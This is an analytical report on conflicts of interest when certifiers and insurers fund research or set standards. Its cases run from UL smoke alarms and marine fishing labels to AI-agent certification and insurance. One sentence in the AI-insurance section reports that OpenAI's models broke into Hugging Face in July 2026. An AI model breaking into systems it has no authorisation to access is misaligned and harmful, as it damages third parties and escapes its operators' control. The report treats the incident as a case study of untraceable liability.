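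UL and the Fire Protection Research Foundation, an affiliate of the National Fire Protection Association, studied smoke in a year-long project that cost $700,000. UL supplied more than $500,000 of that, partly for measuring equipment, according to EHS Today's *Fire Safety Study Lauded* (2007). The other sponsors included the US Centers for Disease Control and alarm sellers including Kidde, First Alert's parent BRK Brands, GE Security and Honeywell, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Smoke Study Updates Knowledge of Residential Materials' Combustion* (2007).

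*Smoke Characterization Project* (Fabian and Gandhi, 2007) reports measurements of the smoke from 27 natural and synthetic materials, burned alone and in combination. It lists all the sponsors at the front, so readers can see at once that alarm makers helped pay for the research. It also lists a panel that included people from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the University of Maryland and the state fire marshals' association. The panel gave outsiders a way to object, but UL provided most of the funding and ran the project, and two UL employees wrote the final report.

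The report suggested adding polyurethane foam to UL 217's test fires. A new edition of the standard in 2015 added flaming and smouldering foam fires. It also added a cooking test to discourage alarms that sound whenever someone fries food, because people disconnect alarms that annoy them. The standard still did not prescribe a sensor, so a maker could use either kind, or both, if the alarm passed.

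UL's smoke alarm research comes close to the evidence that defenders of certifiers' funding need. UL paid for the research, learned that its own standard used unrepresentative smoke, published the result, and supported a harder test. But changing the test probably cost UL very little, and UL could charge for testing the alarms that makers had to redesign. The makers might also gain, since households would have a reason to replace working alarms. These incentives do not make the stricter standard wrong.

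Outsiders had found much of the underlying problem before UL's study. In 2004 NIST published tests in which ionisation alarms responded somewhat faster to flaming fires, while photoelectric alarms often responded considerably faster to smouldering ones. UL's study added a detailed account of why the smoke differed. The new test fires took another eight years to enter the standard, and manufacturers then had several more years to comply.

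Public research had moved faster at first. In 1975 UL adopted performance standards that the government's Center for Fire Research had recommended for single-station smoke detectors, the kind people install separately in a home. The scientists who wrote the recommendations had no alarms or certificates to sell, and UL could publish the standards and test products against them without paying for the science.

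On balance, the 2007 study probably did some good, because the later tests more closely resemble a modern house fire. Nobody has shown that the sponsors distorted its findings. It is harder to establish whether the study saved lives, since old alarms stay on ceilings for years and many fatal fires happen in homes without a working alarm. A useful study would compare similar homes with alarms certified before and after the tests changed.

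### 3D printers

UL's research on 3D printers is the clearest documented case of a provider's funding leading to a standard. Desktop 3D printers typically melt plastic filament to build objects in layers, which releases particles and chemical vapours. In 2015 UL's non-profit side began a two-year study of these emissions with the Georgia Institute of Technology and Emory University's school of public health. UL described its spending as an investment in independent health research, according to I-Connect007's *UL Releases Summit Proceedings for Safety Science of 3D Printing*.

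Researchers from UL and Georgia Tech found that many desktop printers emit ultrafine particles while running. These particles may be a health concern because they are small enough to travel deep into the lungs (UL, 2018). The researchers summarised their work in four scientific reports and published two papers in *Aerosol Science and Technology*.

The resulting standard, Underwriters Laboratories' *ANSI/CAN/UL 2904* (2019), covers free-standing printers in homes, schools, offices and libraries. In the two-day test, a laboratory places the printer in a chamber with a clean air supply and measures its emissions before, during and after printing. The calculation also allows for particles that are lost inside the chamber and would otherwise be missed.

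UL Chemical Safety, which led the research, announced in 2018 that the standard was based on its work with Georgia Tech and further collaboration with outside parties. UL 3115, the company's AI criteria, has no such documented link to research.

UL gained a new service because its commercial arm sells GREENGUARD certificates for low-emission products, and a printer can earn one by passing UL 2904. UL Standards & Engagement said the standard would increase the availability of low-emission printers, which would help buyers and bring in more testing work. Makers of cleaner printers could gain an advantage if schools and parents looked for the certificate.

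The advice UL gave with the research illustrates the conflict. It told users to ventilate the room, keep the nozzle at the lower end of the recommended temperature range, stand away from the machine, and use printers and filaments that a laboratory had tested for low emissions. UL could earn money only from the last suggestion, though it was still sensible advice.

Better ventilation could reduce particle levels about as much as a cleaner printer. In a room where the air mixes well, the steady level of particles is roughly proportional to the printer's emission rate divided by the ventilation rate, so either halving the emissions or doubling the fresh air would cut the level by about half. A school would need to know what each option costs, but a certifier has more reason to study printer emissions than ventilation.

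UL probably did not invent the hazard. In 2013, before UL's study began, researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology reported that desktop printers emitted large numbers of ultrafine particles. UL also held a meeting with more than 45 participants, including printer makers, public health specialists and school users. Their interests differed, so they could challenge both the evidence and the plans for a standard.

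The case therefore shows a conflict of interest and a plausible benefit, with no sign of harm. Lower emissions are desirable if nothing else gets worse, but nobody has shown how many illnesses the certificate prevents. A laboratory that doesn't sell printer certificates could provide a strong outside check by testing certified and uncertified models in ordinary classrooms. If the certified models did much better there, UL's investment would look like a good example of a certifier finding a real hazard and doing something useful about it.

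### The Marine Stewardship Council

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) is a charity that sets a standard for sustainable fishing and owns the blue label on certified seafood. Independent assessors decide whether a fishery meets the standard, and the fishery pays for the assessment. MSC earns its money later, when companies pay to put the label on their products. A wholly owned subsidiary handles the licensing (Marine Stewardship Council, 2025).

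The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) does not decide whether an individual fishery is certified, but it does control the standard. Its annual report for the year to March 2026, *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood*, gives an income of £36.9 million, of which 93.2%, or about £34.4 million, came from licensing the label. Three of the five members of the board that oversees licences and fees are trustees of the charity, and a fourth is its chief executive. The trustees also have overall charge of the standard.

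If a stricter standard drove away fisheries whose catch brought in a tenth of MSC's licence income, the charity would lose about £3.4 million a year. One client, the Alaska pollock fishery, catches nearly 1.5 million tonnes a year, almost a tenth of all the fish in MSC's programme. Even a charity that sincerely wants healthier oceans can find it expensive to tell a fishery of that size that it no longer qualifies.

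MSC also has a reason to be strict, because a scandal could damage the income from every certified fishery at once. The same report puts trust in the label at 81%, based on a survey that MSC commissioned. But most shoppers cannot check the state of a fish population, so their trust may depend more on publicity than on the quality of the standard.

The Marine Stewardship Council puts 5% of its licence royalties into its Ocean Stewardship Fund, which also takes money from donors. The fund has awarded £9 million since 2019, including £1.1 million across 26 grants in the latest year. It supports fishery improvements and research on accidental catches, marine habitats and the effects of climate change, according to WeAreAquaculture.

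One current grant funds work in Namibia on keeping seals away from fishing gear. A fishery there is working with the University of St Andrews and the technology's developer on a precisely tuned sound that startles seals without damaging their hearing. Existing devices are bulky, may disturb other species and lose their effect as animals get used to them. If the new one works, seals will benefit regardless of whether people buy labelled fish.

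Other grants are more directly connected to MSC's business. The fund has paid for "gap analyses" of 23 fisheries in ten countries, each comparing a fishery with MSC's own standard. It also paid for an analysis of seven Chinese shellfish fisheries, three of which have since entered assessment. Fisheries that pass can bring in royalties for MSC. This may be a very good way to improve fishing, but the research examines how fisheries can meet the standard, not whether a different standard would protect fish better.

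MSC spends much more on the standard itself. Policy work and maintenance took about £8.3 million, or 22.8% of its £36.6 million expenditure. A technical board with members from several countries advises the trustees, and a separate council includes fishing companies and conservation groups. MSC is now revising its fisheries standard. Its published accounts of the fund do not connect any particular grant with a change to the standard, so the documented link between grants and the standard is weaker than for UL 2904.

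By the Marine Stewardship Council's (MSC) own count, certified and other participating fisheries made 675 improvements in three years, including 262 that helped endangered species or reduced accidental catches. A trawl fishery in British Columbia, working with environmental groups, cut its accidental catch of coral and sponge by almost 90%. But the MSC's count gives a small change in record-keeping the same weight as a large fall in animal deaths, and some fisheries might have changed their methods without the MSC.

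Outside scientists have been less positive. In 2012 the fisheries scientist Rainer Froese and the lawyer Alexander Proelss reported that nearly a third of the MSC-certified fish stocks with enough data were overfished and still under too much fishing pressure. Scientists at MSC objected to the study's definition of "overfished", which included any stock below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. They argued that healthy stocks rise and fall around that size, so fishery managers normally set the limit much lower.

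A hypothetical fish stock might give its largest sustainable catch at 100,000 tonnes. If the stock were at 80,000 tonnes, Froese and Proelss would call it overfished, but a manager who drew the line at half the ideal size, 50,000 tonnes, would not. They could agree on the size of the stock and still disagree on whether the label was deserved. Whoever chooses the definition therefore has a great deal of influence, and MSC earns more if more fish qualify.

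MSC has revised its standard since 2012, so the old figure is not a sound basis for judging the fisheries it certifies today. The evidence so far establishes a serious conflict of interest and some credible local improvements, but not that royalties corrupted the standard. How much the label protects fish is still disputed. Funding a few studies of stricter definitions, with authors MSC did not choose, would test MSC's independence better than another gap analysis.

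### A letter about a boiler part

A committee can also serve a member's business without paying for any science. The best-documented example is the US Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, publishes a safety code for boilers. The code was formally advisory, but 46 states had adopted it, so a company would struggle to sell a product that did not comply.

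The case concerned a device that cuts off the fuel to a boiler when the water gets too low. Without enough water, a boiler can overheat or explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a smaller company, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a time delay. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won Brooklyn Union Gas as a customer, which had been buying from McDonnell & Miller for several years.

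John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and some colleagues met the chairman, T. R. Hardin, over dinner, a lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court. They decided to ask ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the question to get a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

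ASME's staff followed their normal routine and passed the letter to Hardin, who answered a question he had helped to write. Hardin treated the reply as "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the full subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking its accuracy and sent it on the society's stationery.

The reply warned that water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. The warning was bad engineering, because a maker could place the device higher to allow for the delay. If the water fell an inch a minute and the delay lasted 30 seconds, the device would need to be at least half an inch above the danger point. The code specified the water level by which the fuel had to stop, so a delayed device could comply if it was placed high enough.

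McDonnell & Miller's sales staff nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code. When Hydrolevel complained, the subcommittee, which James by then chaired, confirmed the intent of the first part of the reply. ASME wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not forbid time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested, and customers remained reluctant to buy.

ASME investigated itself after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Hydrolevel's difficulties in 1974, and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. The investigators never discovered that James had helped write the question. This became public the next year, when James testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

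The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though Hardin and James had not acted for its benefit. Six justices supported the result. The majority reasoned that ASME had lent its reputation to committee members "without any meaningful safeguards", and that only ASME could supervise them all. It also reasoned that if ASME could escape liability by not knowing what its committee members did, it would have a reason to avoid finding out.

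Three justices dissented. They thought it unfair to expose a non-profit to triple damages for one fraudulent answer when people sent ASME 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. They had a practical point, since a full committee could hardly debate every question. The majority answered that liability would encourage ASME to find better ways to supervise the people who spoke in its name.

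The harm to Hydrolevel is much clearer than any harm to safety. The court record does not show that the letter caused a boiler accident or that Hydrolevel's device was safer than its rival's. It does show that there were no research grants, so a rule requiring their disclosure would not have exposed the problem. A rule that barred people from judging their own employer's products would have stopped James from answering the letter, but not Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer.

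## Whether liability and insurance losses keep certifiers honest

Hardin's employer insured boilers, so it had a financial reason to prevent explosions. But this gave it no reason to protect Hydrolevel's sales, because Hydrolevel losing a customer would not lead to a claim on a boiler policy. The threat of claims can influence only decisions that might lead to claims. Defenders of provider-funded research expect the threat of losses to make insurers and certifiers look for hazards that existing tests miss.

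Liability and insurance losses can keep certifiers honest only if the losses come soon enough to matter to the people who chose the test, someone can trace them to the certificate, and the certifier pays for them. The likely loss also has to exceed what the certifier gains by keeping the weaker test. If a certified coffee pot burns down a kitchen within a month and the certifier has to pay for the repairs, the certifier will probably examine its test closely, but it may never hear about a fire that happens twelve years later and is covered by the homeowner's insurer.

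Courts usually ask whether a certifier was careless, so one that carefully applied a weak but accepted test may owe nothing in a lawsuit. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay for a covered loss however reasonable its test seemed.

### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. It hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to carry out the assessment that European law required, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP collapsed, so women seeking compensation turned to the certifier.

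One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. A court in Frankenthal dismissed her claim in 2013, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal, according to CMS (2017), another law firm. In April 2015 Germany's highest civil court asked the European Court of Justice what EU rules required of a certifier.

In its ruling of 16 February 2017, the European court considered the certifier's role to be protecting the people who receive the devices, but left national courts to decide whether the certifier owed them compensation (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). It also held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or inspect the maker's business records, though they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply.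 In June 2017, the German court rejected Schmitt's claim.

French courts were harder on TÜV Rheinland. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found it liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court, ruling on further claims, ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 women, a total of €60 million. France's highest court overturned the 2015 decision in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

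A €60 million bill is large enough to worry any certifier, but this one came almost two decades after the first of those visits. Whether TÜV Rheinland had to pay also depended on where each woman sued, although it had done the same work for all of them.

The European ruling matters most for research. Announced visits were a weak way to catch a maker that was hiding its materials, and a surprise visit or chemical test might have worked better. Because the rules did not generally require either, a certifier that followed the accepted method could have a good defence in court. This kind of liability encourages certifiers to follow a standard carefully, but it gives them little reason to pay for research showing that the standard is weak. It might even discourage such research, since a certifier that knew its method missed fraud would find it harder to argue it had acted reasonably.

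### Bond insurers that paid for their own mistakes

A bond insurer promises to pay investors if the borrower doesn't. Unlike a rating agency, it has to pay when it misjudges a bond. *Monoline hangover* (Thornhill, 2008) reports that the two largest bond insurers, MBIA and Ambac, guaranteed $1.2 trillion of debt.

They did this with very little capital. Naked Capitalism's *MBIA, Ambac* (2008), a blog post that relays a financial analysis, puts Ambac's annual premiums at 0.21% of the amount it guaranteed and its guarantees at 143 times its capital. For every $1,000 it guaranteed, Ambac collected about $2.10 a year and held about $7 in capital. Losses of less than 1% of the guaranteed amount could have wiped out its capital, so it had a strong reason to study mortgages closely.

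Some bond insurers avoided CDOs built from mortgage securities, which helped them keep their ratings. Others believed they could withstand the losses, Thornhill reports. MBIA had $30.6 billion of exposure to complex CDOs and did not spell out $8 billion of this until December 2007, according to *Monolines in a world of pain*.

MBIA then wrote down $2.3 billion for the last quarter of 2007. Its chief executive blamed mortgages and three deals built from other CDOs for "unprecedented loss reserving and impairment activity", according to *MBIA announces $2.3 billion Q4 writedown*. *Ambac and MBIA record heavy Q3 losses* reports that Ambac lost $2.4 billion in the third quarter of 2008. Ambac later admitted that its mortgage losses had been "greater than originally anticipated", in a statement quoted in Golobay's *Bond Insurers Post Losses on Weak RMBS*. S&P cut the rating of ACA, a smaller bond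 insurer, from A to CCC in one step (*Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade, Moody's to follow suit*).

These losses fell on the companies that had made the mistakes, were easy to trace, and far exceeded the premiums. But they came too late for the insurers to learn from them. Bond insurers had suffered few large losses before 2008, and years of premiums without claims can look like proof of good judgment. If a disaster comes once in thirty years, an insurer that ignores the risk will look as competent as a careful rival for most of that time, and it can charge less and win more business.

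The bond insurers had money at risk, so they had a reason to want accurate estimates, but they lacked data on a nationwide fall in house prices. The damage also spread beyond the insurers. The European Central Bank's *"Monoline" Financial Guarantors* (2008) explains that the losses weakened the insurers' capital and led people to question the insurers' own ratings, often AAA, on which the value of their guarantees depended.

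### Who pays when a certified AI agent fails

AIUC's reply to the comparison with rating agencies depends on its role in insurance. In November 2025 Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a company that designs, prices and sells policies for insurers, "rather than having our own balance sheet".

In *AIUC-1 Explained*, Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, says this arrangement is already in place. It cites media reports that Beazley is one of the insurers behind the policies. It also says AIUC keeps a commission on premiums and may earn more when claims are low. Lloyd's *Armilla AI* describes a competitor that is also a managing general agent, so AIUC's structure is not unusual.

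The evidence therefore indicates that partner insurers bear the losses and AIUC earns commission. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser reports the founders' argument that losses would hit AIUC "directly". "Indirectly" would be more accurate, because AIUC would lose commission, and perhaps its partners, rather than pay claims. The severity of the effect depends on how much of the commission varies with claims, which none of these accounts states.

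AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Insurance Journal reports that audit results affect whether a company can get cover and at what price. That does not ensure that the audit tests for the right faults.

The published accounts do not list what AIUC's policies exclude, so a buyer would have to read the contract. Other insurers exclude many AI risks. An AI extension from the insurer AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not companies that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS also reproduces an insurance industry table that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. An excluded harm costs the insurer nothing, so the insurer has no financial reason to pay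 for a test that would prevent it.

### A hundred certificates and one large loss

Suppose a certifier sells 100 certificates a year at $50,000 each, which brings in $5 million. Each year there is a 2% chance that a certified system causes an insured loss of $50 million. Research costing $300,000 a year would improve the test and cut that chance to 1%. The $50,000 price is within the range AIUC has given, but the other figures are invented.

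The research would prevent an average of $500,000 in losses a year, so it is worth doing. Whether the certifier would pay for it depends on what the certifier itself stands to lose.

| Who bears the loss | Cost to the certifier if it happens | Certifier's average yearly gain from the research |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier, with enough capital to pay in full | $50 million | $500,000 |
| The certifier, with only $10 million to its name | $10 million | $100,000 |
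| A partner insurer, and the certifier loses one year's profit-based commission | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| A partner insurer, which then leaves and ruins the certifier's $20 million business | $20 million | $200,000 |

A certifier gains more from the research than it costs only if it can pay the whole $50 million loss. A certifier with $10 million goes bankrupt, and someone else bears the remaining $40 million. If a partner bears the loss and the certifier gives up only a year's commission, the certifier has almost no reason to fund the research.

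The last row quantifies the AIUC founders' reply. The threat of ruin matters far more than the lost commission, and it would justify the research if the business were worth more than $30 million. This assumes that insurers would leave after a single loss, but they might decide it was bad luck, particularly if the certifier had followed its own standard.

The partner insurer would still save $500,000 a year, so it could fund the research itself or demand a better test. But it would first have to notice that the test was weak, and the certifier, which knows the test best, has little reason to tell it.

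Experience might not reveal the weakness either. With a 2% chance of a loss each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one. The certifier would collect $50 million in fees during that time.

### Which AI harms could discipline a certifier

Losses are most likely to improve a test when they are frequent, fairly small and easy to trace. CSIS cites a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot that cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. If customer-service agents make many such mistakes, an insurer can find out within a year or so whether certified agents make fewer.

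An insurance contract can make losses easier to trace. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover that pays when an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level. Dattani describes a similar policy that would pay a fixed sum, such as $1 million, for a specified failure without waiting for a court case. An insurer that sold many such policies would soon notice if its test was bad at predicting failures.

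Even small losses do not always reach a company involved in the certification, however. Dattani says that businesses often absorb them without making a claim. A report by AIUC and others estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that were never priced to cover it. Many losses could therefore fall on insurers that had nothing to do with the certificate.

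Cyber insurance shows that frequent claims may not be enough to make insurers demand better security. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead. According to CSIS's summary of their work, the insurers set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) extends these doubts to AI. A response by someone who works for AIUC, published by the Institute for Law & AI, also treats it as an open question whether outside verification will "devolve into box-ticking exercises".

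CSIS argues that cyber insurers never got the tools to see how secure their customers were, and that AI insurers could do better with independent verification. This is plausible, though the paper's sponsor, Fathom, is a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations.

The threat of loss is much weaker for catastrophes. Under a policy with a $50 million limit, the insurer pays the same whether the harm comes to $50 million or $50 billion. It would gain more from a test that prevented twenty losses of $5 million than from one that prevented a single disaster. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a developer also has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm could be once damages would bankrupt it and exhaust its insurance. The article suggests punitive damages as a remedy.

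Many AI products also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer might have years of good results and then lose more than its capital in a week, much as bond insurers did when many mortgages defaulted at the same time.

Other harms may never become a certifier's loss. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged responsibility within days of the victim's announcement. But Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and little leverage over it. It asked for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but had not received it when CSIS described the case. Harm is even harder to trace when an AI hiring tool unfairly rejects people, because applicants rarely learn why an employer turned them down.

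Kvist proposes handling catastrophic risk by first insuring losses in the millions, then larger ones as data accumulate. He points to American nuclear power, where he says operators must carry insurance but the government takes on damage above about $15 billion. This arrangement lets private insurers inspect plants and enforce good practice, even though they could not pay for the worst accident.

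Liability and insurance losses can keep certifiers honest about large failures only if insurers can learn about them from small ones. A chatbot's refund mistakes reveal little about whether a model could help someone create a dangerous virus. AIUC-1 includes checks for some wider harms, such as large-scale cyberattacks, although Kvist says these may not be a priority for individual buyers. AIUC included them partly because one serious incident could set back the whole industry, which is some evidence that a certifier can consider more than the next insurance claim. Kvist also said the checks had to be practical and affordable. Expensive research on rare disasters would probably need a funder that does not depend on certificates or claims to justify the cost.

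## Which safeguards have worked when tested

Other safeguards matter more when losses come too late to keep a certifier honest. Researchers have tested a few of them on pollution auditors, factory inspectors, advisers and heart researchers, but nobody seems to have tested any on a certifier's grants to scientists.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories paid about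 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for a new system with four parts:

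1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

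Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The figures below follow from the estimates by Duflo and colleagues.

| Out of 100 pollution readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85 | 67 |
| Within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56 | 62 |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29 | 5 |

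False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors. But for soot and dust, auditors in the new system still reported 39% of readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the fall came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme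 readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant under that system got the whole package and there were too few plants to test the parts separately. The pollution reported under the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recent recheck. These findings are only hints, because the researchers did not randomise either change.

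Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, an auditor known to be lenient would still attract customers, even if somebody occasionally checked the readings.

The experiment is strong evidence that a regulator can reduce the client-pays conflict, and the closest thing to a trial of the assigned credit raters that the US Senate voted for in 2010. It is weaker evidence about the unconscious bias that Bazerman and his colleagues describe, since many of these auditors were probably making up numbers knowingly. The experiment also did not test the measurement methods themselves. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same way as the auditors, so they would have missed any pollutant that the method missed.

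### Who pays the factory inspector

Clothing and electronics brands often send inspectors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and illegally low wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these inspections, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compared different inspections of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories should not affect the results.

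Inspectors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per inspection. They recorded 0.6 fewer, a drop of 8%, when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the inspection. They recorded 0.3 fewer, a drop of 4%, when someone on the team had inspected that factory before. Training helped a little. A team would record about one more violation if its best-trained member had taken seven more courses. All-male teams recorded fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams. Surprise visits turned up slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

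The payers were not randomly assigned, although the auditing company's managers said that brands did not use a factory's record to decide who paid. Nobody rechecked the factories, so a shorter list of violations might occasionally be the more accurate one. Still, the findings point in the same direction as the Gujarat results.

Payment had a much smaller effect here than the Gujarat package did, possibly because all the inspectors worked for the same company, so the data don't cover factories that look for a more lenient one. If so, the power to choose the inspector may matter more than who pays. For research, it would then be more urgent to stop a certifier from choosing its scientists than from paying them.

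### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is inexpensive, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with 146 students and six jars of coins holding between $10.01 and $27.06 (*COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*). Some students guessed how much money was in a jar, with advice from others who could examine it more closely. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. The experiment had three versions (Decision Science News, *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*). In the first, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the second and third, advisers earned more when the guess was high, but the guessers knew this only in the third.

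Disclosure made the advice more biased. Some advisers exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, and some felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. The people who received the advice did not discount it enough to compensate.

An invented example shows how a warning can leave people worse off. Suppose a jar holds $15. Without disclosure, the adviser says $20 and the guesser settles on $18. With disclosure, the adviser says $25 and the suspicious guesser takes off $5, settling on $20. The guesser discounts the advice more with disclosure, but the guess is $5 too high instead of $3.

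Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, explains why people find it hard to discount a number they have heard. In one earlier study, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then estimated the year Attila the Hun was defeated. Their answers were biased towards the number they had just calculated, although it was obviously irrelevant.

Later studies identify conditions in which disclosure works better. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, confirmed both reasons for exaggerating, but also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. In other experiments, feedback, penalties or professional norms reduced the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these encouraging results would hold in ordinary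 life, because the experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their doubt is relevant to research funded by certifiers, because a scientist with a certifier's grant usually believes the findings.

Unlike a student looking at a jar, a standards committee has time, expertise and several studies to read, so disclosure may well help it more. But the 2011 result suggests that it also needs an independent study to compare with the sponsored one.

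Cain also found that people may go to some trouble to avoid situations that require disclosure. A certifier could do this by giving through a foundation or supplying free equipment, so a disclosure rule should cover both and trace the money back to the sale of certificates. Disclosure is still useful because nobody can exclude a conflicted scientist or measure the effect of sponsorship without knowing who paid.

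### Registering a study before it starts

A researcher who measures many outcomes can report the most favorable one afterwards. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. At least one will show a benefit about 22% of the time. Registration reduces this problem by making researchers name their main outcome publicly before they begin.

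*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

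Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported success. That is almost the same as the 57% before 2000, so registration is a plausible explanation for the fall.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. Tougher comparisons do not seem to explain the change, because trials compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods. Industry had not stopped supporting the trials either, since companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later ones. A shortage of good new drugs is also an unlikely explanation, because regulators had already approved the treatments.

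Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The government institute had also become more involved in designing and running the trials. Registration began for every trial at about the same time, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall.

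The gap between sponsored and independent research also persists when trials are registered. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?*, a study of registered heart trials, found positive results in 30 of 55 industry-funded trials and 7 of 28 others. Under registration, companies can still choose which drugs and questions to study, and a certifier could likewise avoid studying what its test misses.

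### The international rules on impartiality

Certifiers already work under detailed rules on conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies ISO/IEC 17065* (2014) reproduces that standard's main requirements.

Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners, finances and contracts, and show how it removes or reduces them. It cannot design or make the products it certifies, or sell consultancy to its clients. It must have a committee or similar mechanism to oversee its impartiality, in which no single interest predominates. The certifier's own staff count as a single interest. If managers ignore the committee's advice, the committee may go to the authorities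 or the accreditor.

According to training slides from IAS (2021), an accreditation body, ISO/IEC 17021-1 similarly requires certifiers to document the risks from their relationships, how they deal with those risks, and any that remain.

These rules are meant to keep certification honest, and the impartiality requirements do not mention research funding. A certifier must publish a description of how it gets its money, but not of the research it funds. If a foundation owns the certifier, the certifier must ensure that the foundation's activities do not compromise certification. This requirement does not protect the foundation's research from the certifier's commercial interests.

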